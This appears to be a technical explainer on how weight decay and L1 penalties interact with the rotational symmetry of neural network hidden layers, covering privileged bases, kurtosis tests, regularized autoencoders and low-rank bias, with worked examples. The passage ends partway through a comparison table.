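# Weight decay, L1 penalties and the rotational symmetry of trained representations

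## Rotating a hidden layer, and what a privileged basis is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers. A weight matrix maps one layer's vector to the next, and training adjusts the numbers in this matrix. The vector h that a layer produces for an input is the layer's representation of that input. Each coordinate of h is a neuron, and the value at that coordinate is the neuron's activation. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output.

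Some hidden layers have a rotational symmetry, meaning that one can rotate h, apply the opposite rotation to the weights around it, and get a network with different neurons but exactly the same outputs. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its internals, and in such a layer the computed function gives no reason to study single neurons rather than other directions. Regularization pushes training towards small weights or activations, and it either preserves or breaks the symmetry depending on its form.

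### Two matrices and a change of coordinates

The smallest example has two weight matrices with nothing between them:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

We can replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, where G is any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as h has neurons. The new network computes (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x, so y stays the same for every input, while the representation changes from h to Gh.

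A rotation is the special case where G is an orthogonal matrix R, meaning that RᵀR = I. Orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections, preserve lengths and angles. The inverse of R is its transpose, so the new weights are RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ.

Suppose W₁ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and W₂ is the row (1, 1). The input (1, 1) gives h = (2, 1) and y = 3. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees turns h into (0.71, 2.12) and W₂ into (0, 1.41), so y is still 3. Before the rotation, each neuron depends on one input, and the output depends on both neurons. Afterward, each neuron mixes both inputs, and the output depends only on the second neuron. The two networks compute the same function, but neuron-by-neuron descriptions of them would be quite different.

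An orbit is the set of all weight settings that can be reached from one another by such function-preserving changes. Rotations alone supply one free angle in a layer of two neurons and 499,500 in a layer of 1,000. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) treats this surplus of equivalent settings as a central obstacle to reverse engineering, because the weights and activations we happen to find obscure what the network computes.

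### Where real networks have the symmetry

When the two-matrix network is trained to reproduce its own input, it is a linear autoencoder. It compresses the input through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) points out that without regularization this model learns the subspace spanned by the top principal directions of the data (those along which the data vary most) but cannot learn the directions themselves, because every invertible G gives an equally good solution.

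Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain the same structure in several places. An attention head scores how relevant one position in a text is to another by taking the inner product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K x′. The score depends on the two matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so applying the same rotation to the queries and keys leaves it unchanged, as *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains. The matrices that produce and read a head's values also matter only through their product. The same is true of the two thin matrices B and A in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains only an added update BA. Replacing B with BQ and A with QᵀA gives the same update for any rotation Q.

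Position encoding can shrink the query and key symmetry. Many language models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on position in the text. These rotations come between the query and key matrices, so a general G no longer cancels. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that when the rotary frequencies all differ, one can still rotate and rescale each coordinate pair separately but cannot mix pairs. For a head with 64 dimensions, that leaves 64 degrees of freedom out of 4,096. The value side keeps its full freedom, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026).

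The largest case is the residual stream, the running vector that every block of a transformer reads from and adds its result to. Blocks read and write it through full linear maps, which leaves normalization as the only obstacle. RMSNorm, a common form, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies by a gain α:

RMSNorm(h) = αh / RMS(h)

A rotation does not change the length of h, so RMSNorm(Rh) = R·RMSNorm(h) whenever α is a single number. A general G changes lengths, so the stream is symmetric only under rotations. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that a whole transformer's predictions stay the same if we rotate the embedding that starts the stream and every matrix that writes to it, then counter-rotate every matrix that reads from it, including the last one, which produces the predictions. The same R must be used throughout because each block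 adds its output to the stream.

Many models deviate from this form in small ways. If RMSNorm has a separate gain for each coordinate, the gains do not commute with R, but one can multiply them into the next weight matrix and recover the symmetric form. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues absorb the subtraction into neighbouring matrices too. Folding these operations into the weights shows only that the finished function can be written in the symmetric form. During training, the separate gains are still parameters attached to single coordinates.

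In practice, the symmetry holds despite rounding error. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a transformer with a single-gain RMSNorm, then applied random rotations to its weights and measured the test loss again. The rotations changed the loss, about 3.02 in the baseline model, by far less than changing the random seed for training does. Ashkboos and colleagues used the symmetry to compress Llama 2 70B. They rotated its representations onto their principal directions and cut the least important coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters while keeping 99% of the model's performance on standard tasks.

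### What an elementwise nonlinearity changes

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately between some of their matrices. ReLU, the best-known example, replaces negative activations with zero. For h = (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, a counter-rotation in the next layer cannot undo the effect of rotating before ReLU.

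In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) determine which matrices A satisfy σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for a given nonlinearity σ, all h and some fixed B. If σ leaves its input unchanged, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder neurons and multiply each by a positive number qualify, and for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only reorderings do. In both cases, only finitely many rotations qualify. The researchers also transformed the weights just before a ReLU in a small image classifier and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

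A single transformer therefore has both kinds of layer. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* when they aligned independently trained models before averaging their weights. They allowed one rotation for the whole residual stream, but essentially only reorderings of the neurons inside each feed-forward block, where the nonlinearity is.

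### Privileged, axis-aligned, interpretable

A basis is a set of coordinate directions, and it is privileged if the architecture, the objective or the training procedure treats those directions differently from others. The term became common in interpretability research through work at Anthropic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains it with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. One can multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the following weights without affecting the network's output, so there is no reason to expect a single embedding coordinate to mean anything. An activation function removes that freedom, so it is worth asking what a neuron means.

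A solution is axis-aligned if the directions that matter in it coincide with single neurons. A privileged basis does not guarantee this alignment, and superposition is the standard example. A layer with more features to represent than neurons can assign the features to nearly perpendicular directions, each spread over several neurons, with some interference between them. Every neuron then responds to several unrelated features, even if a ReLU makes the neuron basis privileged.

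A neuron is interpretable if people can say what it responds to. Alignment doesn't guarantee this, since a direction may matter to the computation without matching any human concept. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separate two claims that are often made together: that the same axes recur in independently trained systems, and that axes match nameable content. They tested both on the residual streams of 12 language models. For each unit of a target, such as another model or a linguistic feature, they picked the single best-correlated coordinate, measured that correlation on fresh sentences, and repeated the procedure after a random rotation. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher in the original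 coordinates for every pair of models. Rotation also reduced alignment with grammatical and semantic features. A rotation optimized for alignment did far better than the original coordinates on every target. The neurons in these streams are therefore slightly special, but they are far from holding one feature each.

### Three places where a basis can enter

The residual stream result seems odd because the function a transformer computes gives the stream's coordinates no special role. But the function is only one of three things that can privilege a basis. The others are the objective (the loss on the data plus any penalty) and the combination of update rule and initial weights.

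Write θ for the pair (W₁, W₂) and R·θ for the rotated pair (RW₁, W₂Rᵀ). An objective L is invariant if a rotation does not change its value:

L(R·θ) = L(θ)

Rotating the hidden layer leaves the loss on the data unchanged when that loss depends on the weights only through W₂W₁. A penalty has to be checked separately, because it depends on the weights or activations themselves and can differ between two settings with identical outputs. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of absolute values, can change under rotation. The vector (1, 0) has an absolute sum of 1, and rotating it by 45 degrees raises the sum to about 1.41. Objectives can also break the symmetry without any penalty. Matryoshka learning trains the leading coordinates of a representation to be useful without the rest. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er,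 2026) shows that this gives the coordinates an identity and an order tied to the task.

An update rule U, which takes the current weights to the next ones, is equivariant if rotating its starting point rotates its result:

U(R·θ) = R·U(θ)

Gradient descent on an invariant objective has this property. Differentiating the invariance condition gives ∇L(R·θ) = R·∇L(θ), so a step of size η from the rotated weights lands at R·θ − η∇L(R·θ) = R·(θ − η∇L(θ)), the rotated copy of the ordinary step. The argument fails for a general invertible G because W₁ transforms by G while its gradient transforms by the inverse transpose of G, and the two agree only if G is a rotation. Rotations therefore deserve separate attention even in purely linear layers, where the function has a much larger symmetry.

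If one training step is equivariant, then by induction so is a whole run. Suppose also that the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance. A rotated draw is then exactly as probable as the original, so the final weights θ and R·θ are equally likely too. Each run still ends at a particular point of its orbit, but training has no tendency to end where features line up with neurons.

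Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give this argument for rotations of a network's input, and the algebra carries over to a hidden layer. They list the training choices that preserve each symmetry. For rotations, these are gradient descent with or without momentum, Gaussian initial weights and an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights. Adam, the optimizer most widely used for transformers, preserves a smaller symmetry because it rescales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history. Singh shows that Adam's updates are equivariant under signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip signs, but not under rotations in general. The argument fails if even one training choice breaks the symmetry. For example, drawing initial weights uniformly from an interval breaks rotational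 symmetry, because the weights are then distributed over a cube, and rotating a cube can change which points it covers.

### Kurtosis as a test of alignment

Breaking the symmetry makes alignment possible, and whether a trained layer is in fact aligned is a matter for measurement. A common measure is kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Elhage and colleagues compute it across the neurons of a layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and then average over many tokens. For a representation with d neurons and a mean activation near zero,

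kurtosis(h) = d · Σhᵢ⁴ / (Σhᵢ²)²

If one neuron carries the entire vector, the value is d. If all activations have the same magnitude, it is 1.

The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector have a kurtosis near 3. Sampling each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector to the desired length gives a random direction, because the samples are distributed equally in all directions. Rescaling does not affect kurtosis, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The exact average over random directions is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.995 for the 1,280 coordinates of the transformer that Elhage and colleagues studied, and a single vector of that width typically differs from this average by about 0.14. As a control, one can apply a single fixed random rotation to the same activations and compute the kurtosis again. In trained transformers, the kurtosis is well above 3 in the original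 coordinates and almost exactly 3 after rotation.

A kurtosis well above 3 in a wide layer is good evidence that large activations concentrate on particular neurons. It does not identify the cause, which may be the function, the objective or the optimizer, or mean that the neurons are interpretable. A kurtosis of 3 is even weaker evidence, because features aligned with the neurons can also produce it. Elhage and colleagues note that this can happen when the features' own activations are Gaussian. It can also happen with sparse features. For example, if each neuron holds one feature that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean square and the mean fourth power are both 1/3. The kurtosis is then (1/3)/(1/9) = 3, the same as for a random orientation, even though the layer is perfectly aligned.

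## L2 weight decay: what it fixes and what it leaves free

An L2 penalty cannot line features up with neurons, because rotating a hidden layer leaves the sum of squared weights, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. The penalty does fix the scale of the weights on either side of the layer, and it pushes the map they form together towards low rank.

### The penalty is constant along a rotation orbit

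Write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of W. It equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀW, so for any rotation R

‖RW‖² = tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW) = ‖W‖²

R rotates each column of W without changing its length, so ‖W‖², the sum of the squared column lengths, stays the same. Replacing W₂ with W₂Rᵀ likewise rotates the rows of W₂ and leaves ‖W₂‖² unchanged.

The earlier example had W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = (1, 1), so its squared weights sum to 5 + 2 = 7. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees turns the entries of W₁ into 1.41, −0.71, 1.41 and 0.71. Their squares are 2, 0.5, 2 and 0.5, which again add up to 5. W₂ becomes (0, 1.41) and still contributes 2, so the total is still 7.

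The loss on the data, ℓ, depends only on the product W₂W₁, so with a penalty coefficient λ the full objective

L(W₁, W₂) = ℓ(W₂W₁) + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

has the same value at every point of a rotation orbit. The two matrices could even have different coefficients, because a rotation preserves each sum separately. Only coefficients that differ between neurons would break the symmetry.

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation, which *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) describes as its standard motivation. Suppose we give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance s². The negative logarithm of this prior is ‖W‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. If the data loss is a negative log-likelihood, minimizing L with λ = 1/(2s²) finds the most probable weights given the data. The prior is isotropic, so its density depends only on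 the length of the weight vector, not its direction. The posterior density is therefore the same at θ and at R·θ, and no network on an orbit is more probable than the others given the data.

The Gaussian is the only distribution that is both independent across coordinates and the same in all directions, as Maxwell showed in his argument about the velocities of gas molecules. The prior that corresponds to an L1 penalty is also independent across weights, but its contours have corners on the coordinate axes.

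### Gradient descent with L2 rotates with its starting point

Let E be the matrix of derivatives of the data loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. By the chain rule, the gradient of the data loss is W₂ᵀE for W₁ and EW₁ᵀ for W₂. The penalty adds 2λW₁ and 2λW₂, so a gradient step of size η is

W₁ ← (1 − 2ηλ)W₁ − ηW₂ᵀE

W₂ ← (1 − 2ηλ)W₂ − ηEW₁ᵀ

The factor 1 − 2ηλ shrinks every weight by the same fraction, which is why people call the penalty weight decay. (The two notions come apart in Adam.)

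Now start from the rotated weights RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ. The product is the same, so E is too. The gradient for the first matrix becomes (W₂Rᵀ)ᵀE = RW₂ᵀE, and the step gives

(1 − 2ηλ)RW₁ − ηRW₂ᵀE = R[(1 − 2ηλ)W₁ − ηW₂ᵀE]

This is R times the ordinary step. The calculation for W₂ is the same, with Rᵀ on the right. Both results hold with weight decay because it multiplies the whole matrix by a single number, which commutes with every rotation.

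The property also holds for training on random batches if both runs use the same batches. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) makes the corresponding point about rotations of the input data. Singh tested the hidden-layer version on pairs of small transformers. The query and key weights of one copy were rotated, and both copies computed the same function at the start. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they stayed as close together as two copies that differed only by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. These runs had no weight decay, but by the calculation above, adding it would not separate the copies.

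*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that, with the Gaussian initial weights described earlier, a fixed rotation R of the activations leaves the distribution of whole training runs unchanged. Suppose some direction v that matters in the trained layer, such as the one along which h varies most, is unique up to sign. Rotating the network turns v into Rv, so v must be equally likely to point in any direction. The probability that v aligns exactly with a neuron is therefore zero, because the coordinate axes of a layer of k neurons meet the unit sphere in only 2k points, which have no area if k is at least 2.

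Even approximate alignment is rare. With two neurons, v falls within one degree of an axis in about 2.2% of runs. With 1,000 neurons, the closest axis is typically about 84 degrees from v.

### From all invertible matrices to rotations

In a purely linear layer, an L2 penalty breaks the larger symmetry under invertible matrices G, because replacing W₁ and W₂ with GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ usually changes the penalty.

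Consider two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with weights that must satisfy W₂W₁ = I, so that the network copies its input. One solution is W₁ = W₂ = I, with an L2 cost of 2 + 2 = 4. Any rotation W₁ = R with W₂ = Rᵀ also costs 4. If we instead choose W₁ = G = diag(2, 1/2), then W₂ = diag(1/2, 2). Each matrix costs 4.25, for a total of 8.5. (Under an L1 penalty, the rotations themselves would differ, with a cost of 4 at 0 degrees and 5.66 at 45 degrees.)

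Singular values explain why rotations are the cheapest solutions. They are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to ‖W‖². If W₁ has singular values s₁ and s₂, then its inverse has 1/s₁ and 1/s₂, and the total cost is

(s₁² + 1/s₁²) + (s₂² + 1/s₂²)

Each bracket is at least 2, because s² + 1/s² − 2 = (s − 1/s)², and it equals 2 only when s = 1. A matrix whose singular values are all 1 is a rotation. Kunin and colleagues state this fact for any number of neurons, as one of the intuitions behind their analysis of autoencoders.

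The L2 penalty reduces the symmetries of a layer of k neurons from invertible matrices, which have k² free parameters, to rotations, which have k(k − 1)/2. In a wide layer, this removes only slightly more than half of the dimensions of symmetry.

We can also follow the reduction during training. Define the imbalance between the two matrices as

D = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

For the network with G = diag(2, 1/2), D is diag(3.75, −3.75). In the limit of very small gradient steps, the data loss's contributions to the change in D cancel, so D keeps its initial value unless there is a penalty. L2 weight decay makes D shrink as e^(−4λt), where t is the step size times the number of steps. Kobayashi and colleagues prove this exponential decline and show that D = 0 at every stationary point, where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero.

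When D = 0, the squared weights into each neuron have the same sum as the squared weights out of it. A rotation turns D into RDRᵀ, which is still zero, so balancing the two matrices does not favor one rotation over another. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* shows a related balance in deeper networks, where stationary points with L2 regularization preserve norms across layers.

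### What a regularized autoencoder recovers

Linear autoencoders show what the penalty contributes when there is a known right answer. Kunin and colleagues began with a puzzle. Plaut (2018) had reported that a trained linear autoencoder yields the principal directions of the data, although the unregularized loss cannot distinguish them from other directions in the same subspace. Plaut's code turned out to include an L2 penalty. Kunin and colleagues therefore studied

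‖X − W₂W₁X‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

where X holds one data point per column with the mean subtracted, W₁ is the encoder and W₂ is the decoder.

With one-dimensional data and a single neuron, the unpenalized minima are all the pairs with w₂w₁ = 1, which form a hyperbola. If the squared data points sum to 4 and λ = 1, only two minima remain, with both weights equal to 0.87 or both equal to −0.87. Flipping both signs is the only orthogonal symmetry a single neuron can have.

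For any number of neurons, their Transpose Theorem states that W₁ = W₂ᵀ wherever the gradient is zero. The proof uses the matrix C = (I − W₂W₁)XXᵀ, which measures how much of the data the network fails to reconstruct. Setting the two gradients to zero gives

W₂ᵀC = λW₁ and CW₁ᵀ = λW₂

Kunin and colleagues use the second equation to show that C is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. This fits the intuition that a penalized network shrinks the data and never amplifies them. Transposing the second equation gives W₁C = λW₂ᵀ, and subtracting the first from it gives

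(W₁ − W₂ᵀ)(C + λI) = 0

All eigenvalues of C + λI are at least λ, so the matrix is invertible and W₁ − W₂ᵀ must be zero. Without a penalty, λ is zero and this last step fails.

The theorem leads to an explicit formula for the minima. Let the columns of U be the top k principal directions, and let σᵢ² be the sum of the squared components of the data along direction i. If these values are distinct and larger than λ, the minima are

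W₂ = UDOᵀ, W₁ = ODUᵀ

Here D is now a diagonal matrix with entries dᵢ = (1 − λ/σᵢ²)^(1/2), and O is any rotation of the k neurons.

The shrinkage factor dᵢ comes from a trade-off along each principal direction. If the network multiplies the data by p in that direction, the reconstruction error is σ²(1 − p)². Encoder and decoder each contribute a factor √p, so the penalty is 2λp. The sum is smallest at p = 1 − λ/σ², or at p = 0 if λ exceeds σ². For λ = 10, the formula gives:

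| σ | σ² | Factor d in each matrix | Overall factor p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| 11 | 121 | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.612 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Strong directions pass through almost unchanged, while directions with σ² below λ disappear no matter how wide the hidden layer is. Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with singular values from 1 to 20 and a layer of ten neurons, which can represent only the ten strongest directions, those with singular values from 11 to 20. The eigenvalues of the trained networks lay on the predicted curves for many values of λ.

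The principal directions are now identifiable as the left singular vectors of the decoder W₂. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and UDOᵀ is such a decomposition of W₂. Because the entries of D differ, the decomposition is unique up to signs. We can also recover the strengths, since σᵢ² = λ/(1 − dᵢ²).

Each neuron generally holds a mixture of the principal directions. The pattern that neuron j adds to the output is column j of W₂, which is the sum of the terms Oⱼᵢdᵢuᵢ over the retained directions uᵢ. If O rotates two neurons by 45 degrees, each adds a mixture of both directions in nearly equal amounts. The objective is the same for every O, so equally good solutions can have different patterns in their individual neurons. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal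 components, eventually*, align each neuron with a single principal direction by penalizing the neurons unequally.

The equal penalty does determine the geometry of the representation. The inner product of the representations of two inputs is the same for every O, because rotations preserve inner products. The sum of squared activations along the i-th column of O is σᵢ² − λ. A principal component analysis of the activations therefore finds the same components at every minimum, although their directions relative to the neurons differ. Without the penalty, an arbitrary G could stretch the representation and change the distances and angles between representations of different inputs.

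This benefit depends on penalizing the two matrices separately. Kunin and colleagues also tried a penalty on ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the product and so keeps the full symmetry under invertible matrices. On images of handwritten digits, with nine hidden neurons, the decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions only under the separate penalties. With ten neurons in use, the objective around a minimum has 100 flat directions under the penalty on the product and 45 under the separate penalties, which is the number of independent rotations of ten neurons.

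### Two squared penalties act as one nuclear norm

The disappearance of weak directions is not peculiar to autoencoders. For a single number w = ab, the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 is |w|, reached when a and b have equal size. A squared penalty on two factors has become an absolute value on their product. For matrices, the corresponding identity is

min ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) = ‖W‖_*

where the minimum is over all pairs with W₂W₁ = W, and ‖W‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of W. (The hidden layer must be wide enough to produce W.) In the two-neuron copying network, W = I has a nuclear norm of 2, half of the minimum cost of 4. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, credit the equivalence to Srebro and colleagues' work of 2004.

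Kobayashi and colleagues extend the result from the best solution to all of training. They show that the local minima of the two objectives correspond, and that the gap between the L2 cost and the nuclear norm shrinks exponentially as the factors become balanced. Weight decay can therefore push towards low rank long before training converges.

A nuclear norm penalty favours low rank because it subtracts the same amount from every singular value, which brings the small ones to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues work this out for a two-matrix linear network trained on uncorrelated inputs of equal variance to minimize half the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. A singular value s of the target becomes s − λ in the trained network, or 0 if s is below λ. For target values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and λ = 0.4, the trained network has 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rank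 falls from five to three. Training a single matrix with the same penalty would divide every value by 1.4, giving 0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.71, and leave the rank at five.

Attention heads contain two such products, query–key and value–output. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay on attention. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both products, and even a coefficient of 0.1, a common choice for large models, lowered it noticeably. In the published weights of Llama 2 7B, the L2 cost and the nuclear norm of the attention products were almost equal, as the theory predicts for balanced factors.

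The effect was weaker in later experiments at larger scale. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained OLMo-2 models with one billion parameters. More decay again lowered the rank, but with decay at 0.1 the query–key and value–output products were both still close to full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query–key product fell by about half, while the value–output product stayed close to full rank. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size at ordinary settings depends on the model and the matrix. Both groups used AdamW, to which the exact L2 theory applies only approximately.

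Some transformers normalize queries and keys, so rescaling the matrices that produce them doesn't change the output. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that an L2 penalty only shrinks every entry of such a matrix by the same factor. Once the gradient from the data vanishes, the penalty changes the matrix's norm but not the relative sizes of its singular values.

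Weight decay can also lower rank through a mechanism that does not require two adjacent matrices. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the bias toward low rank appears only with weight decay and grows with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger decay. An earlier version, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022), explains why. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank at most 1, so a batch of B examples gives an update of rank at most B. Each step also multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2ηλ. After n steps, little remains of the old weights, so the weight matrix is close to the combined recent updates, which have rank at most nB.

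The bound is loose. In one experiment, with batches of six, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.008, the contribution of the old weights falls to 15% after about 1,185 steps. The updates over those steps can have a rank of up to about 7,100, in a network with layers 10,000 neurons wide. However, the bound does not grow with width, and the predicted trends appeared in convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. Without weight decay, batch size had very little effect on rank.

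### Low rank selects a subspace, not axes

A low-rank hidden layer need not have any silent neurons, because rank counts independent directions, and a direction need not line up with a single neuron. Suppose a hidden layer of two neurons carries a single signal z. It could be h = (z, 0), with one silent neuron, or h = (0.71z, 0.71z), with both neurons active. Rotating the first by 45 degrees gives the second, and both networks have the same rank, nuclear norm and L2 penalty. Training from a Gaussian initialization produces a silent neuron with probability zero.

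The same applies to the autoencoder when only three directions have σ² above λ and the hidden layer has ten neurons. The representation occupies only three dimensions of the ten-neuron hidden layer, but all ten neurons generally respond to the input. Strictly, increasing λ prunes dimensions of the hidden layer, although Kobayashi and colleagues describe it in their linear network as pruning hidden neurons. One would have to rotate the layer before deleting neurons.

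A decay rule that targets rank directly still does not itself favour any neuron. Andriianov and colleagues replace ordinary decay with a step that subtracts nearly the same amount from every singular value of a weight matrix W. If W has singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the step subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ. Rotating W to RW turns U into RU, so the subtracted term becomes RUVᵀ and the decay step rotates with the weights. In a 257-million-parameter language model trained with Adam, this rule cut the average effective rank, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, by a factor of 2.17, while validation loss rose by 1.1%.

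## L1 penalties on weights

Rotating a hidden layer changes an L1 penalty, so some points on an orbit cost less than others. Write ‖W‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of all entries of W. With an L1 penalty, the objective is

L(W₁, W₂) = ℓ(W₂W₁) + λ(‖W₁‖₁ + ‖W₂‖₁)

In the earlier example with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = (1, 1), the absolute values of the weights sum to 3 + 2 = 5. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees changes this to 4.24 + 1.41 = 5.66, although the sum of squares stays at 7. The rotation spreads out the weights in W₁, which increases their absolute sum, and concentrates those in W₂, which decreases theirs by a smaller amount.

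A rotation keeps the length of each column of W₁ and each row of W₂ but can change the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In a layer of k neurons, this sum for a vector of length 1 ranges from 1, when the vector lies along one axis, to √k, when all its entries have the same magnitude. With 1,000 neurons, the maximum is about 31.6, and a randomly oriented vector typically has a sum of about 25.2. An L1 penalty can therefore favor alignment with the axes very strongly in a wide layer.

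### Only signed permutations preserve the L1 norm

Signed permutations only reorder neurons and flip their signs, so they preserve the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values. A classical theorem shows that no other linear map on k neurons preserves the L1 norm of every vector. *Ranges of Extremal Processes and Heavy-Tailed Random Walks* (2025) cites Lamperti (1958) for the result and gives a short proof, which is especially simple for L1.

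Suppose a matrix M preserves the L1 norm, and let a and b be two of its columns. They are the images of two coordinate vectors, so each has norm 1. The sum and the difference of those coordinate vectors both have norm 2, so a + b and a − b must also have norm 2. For any two numbers x and y,

|x + y| + |x − y| = 2 max(|x|, |y|)

Adding this up over the coordinates of a and b gives 2 Σ max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) = 4, so Σ max(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) = 2. But Σ(|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|) is also 2, so at every coordinate the larger of |aᵢ| and |bᵢ| equals their sum, which means one of them is zero. Therefore no two columns of M have nonzero entries in the same row. Since M has k nonzero columns and k rows, each column has exactly one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1.

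The theorem also holds for the other Lp norms, (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1 and p ≠ 2. The proof uses the expression |x + y|ᵖ + |x − y|ᵖ − 2|x|ᵖ − 2|y|ᵖ. For p below 2 it is never positive, for p above 2 it is never negative, and in both cases it is zero only if x or y is zero. For p = 2 it is always zero, so it doesn't constrain the columns, and all rotations are allowed.

*Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* explains that the symmetry shrinks abruptly as p moves away from 2, since even p = 1.99 allows only signed permutations. However, how much a rotation changes the norm varies gradually with p. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its L1 norm by 41% but its L1.99 norm by only 0.17%.

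For two neurons, *Classifying Isometries* (2023) lists all eight maps: the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and the reflections across the two axes and the two diagonals. A layer of k neurons has 2ᵏ·k! signed permutations, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. The corresponding networks are isolated points, whereas an L2 penalty leaves a continuous family.

The theorem is about maps that preserve the norm of every possible weight matrix. In a particular network, other rotations can leave the penalty unchanged by coincidence.

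### Alignment with the neighbouring coordinates

Consider again the two-neuron copying network, where W₂W₁ = I. If W₁ is a rotation by an angle t and W₂ is its transpose, each matrix has two entries of size |cos t| and two of size |sin t|. The L1 cost is

4(|cos t| + |sin t|)

This is 4 when the hidden axes coincide with the input axes and 5.66 at 45 degrees.

No other solution has a lower penalty, even if W₁ is not a rotation. The absolute values of a matrix's entries sum to at least its nuclear norm, because the matrix is a sum of matrices with one nonzero entry each, and the nuclear norm of each is the absolute value of that entry. If W₁ has singular values s₁ and s₂, the total penalty is therefore at least (s₁ + 1/s₁) + (s₂ + 1/s₂), which is at least 4. As with the L2 penalty, only a rotation can reach this minimum, and by the formula above it must be aligned with the axes. Counting reflections,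 there are exactly eight minima, one for each signed permutation.

The data loss is the same at every angle, so even a very small λ makes the axes optimal, although the layer turns more slowly when λ is smaller. The L1 penalty has a sharp corner at each minimum. Between 0 and 45 degrees, its slope is 4(cos t − sin t) per radian, which is steepest right next to the axis.

The picture changes if the network has to rotate its input by 45 degrees instead of copying it. W₁ can do part of the rotation, by an angle t, and W₂ the rest:

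| Angle t of W₁ | L2 cost, either task | L1 cost, copying | L1 cost, rotating by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| 22.5 degrees | 4 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| 45 degrees | 4 | 5.66 | 4.83 |

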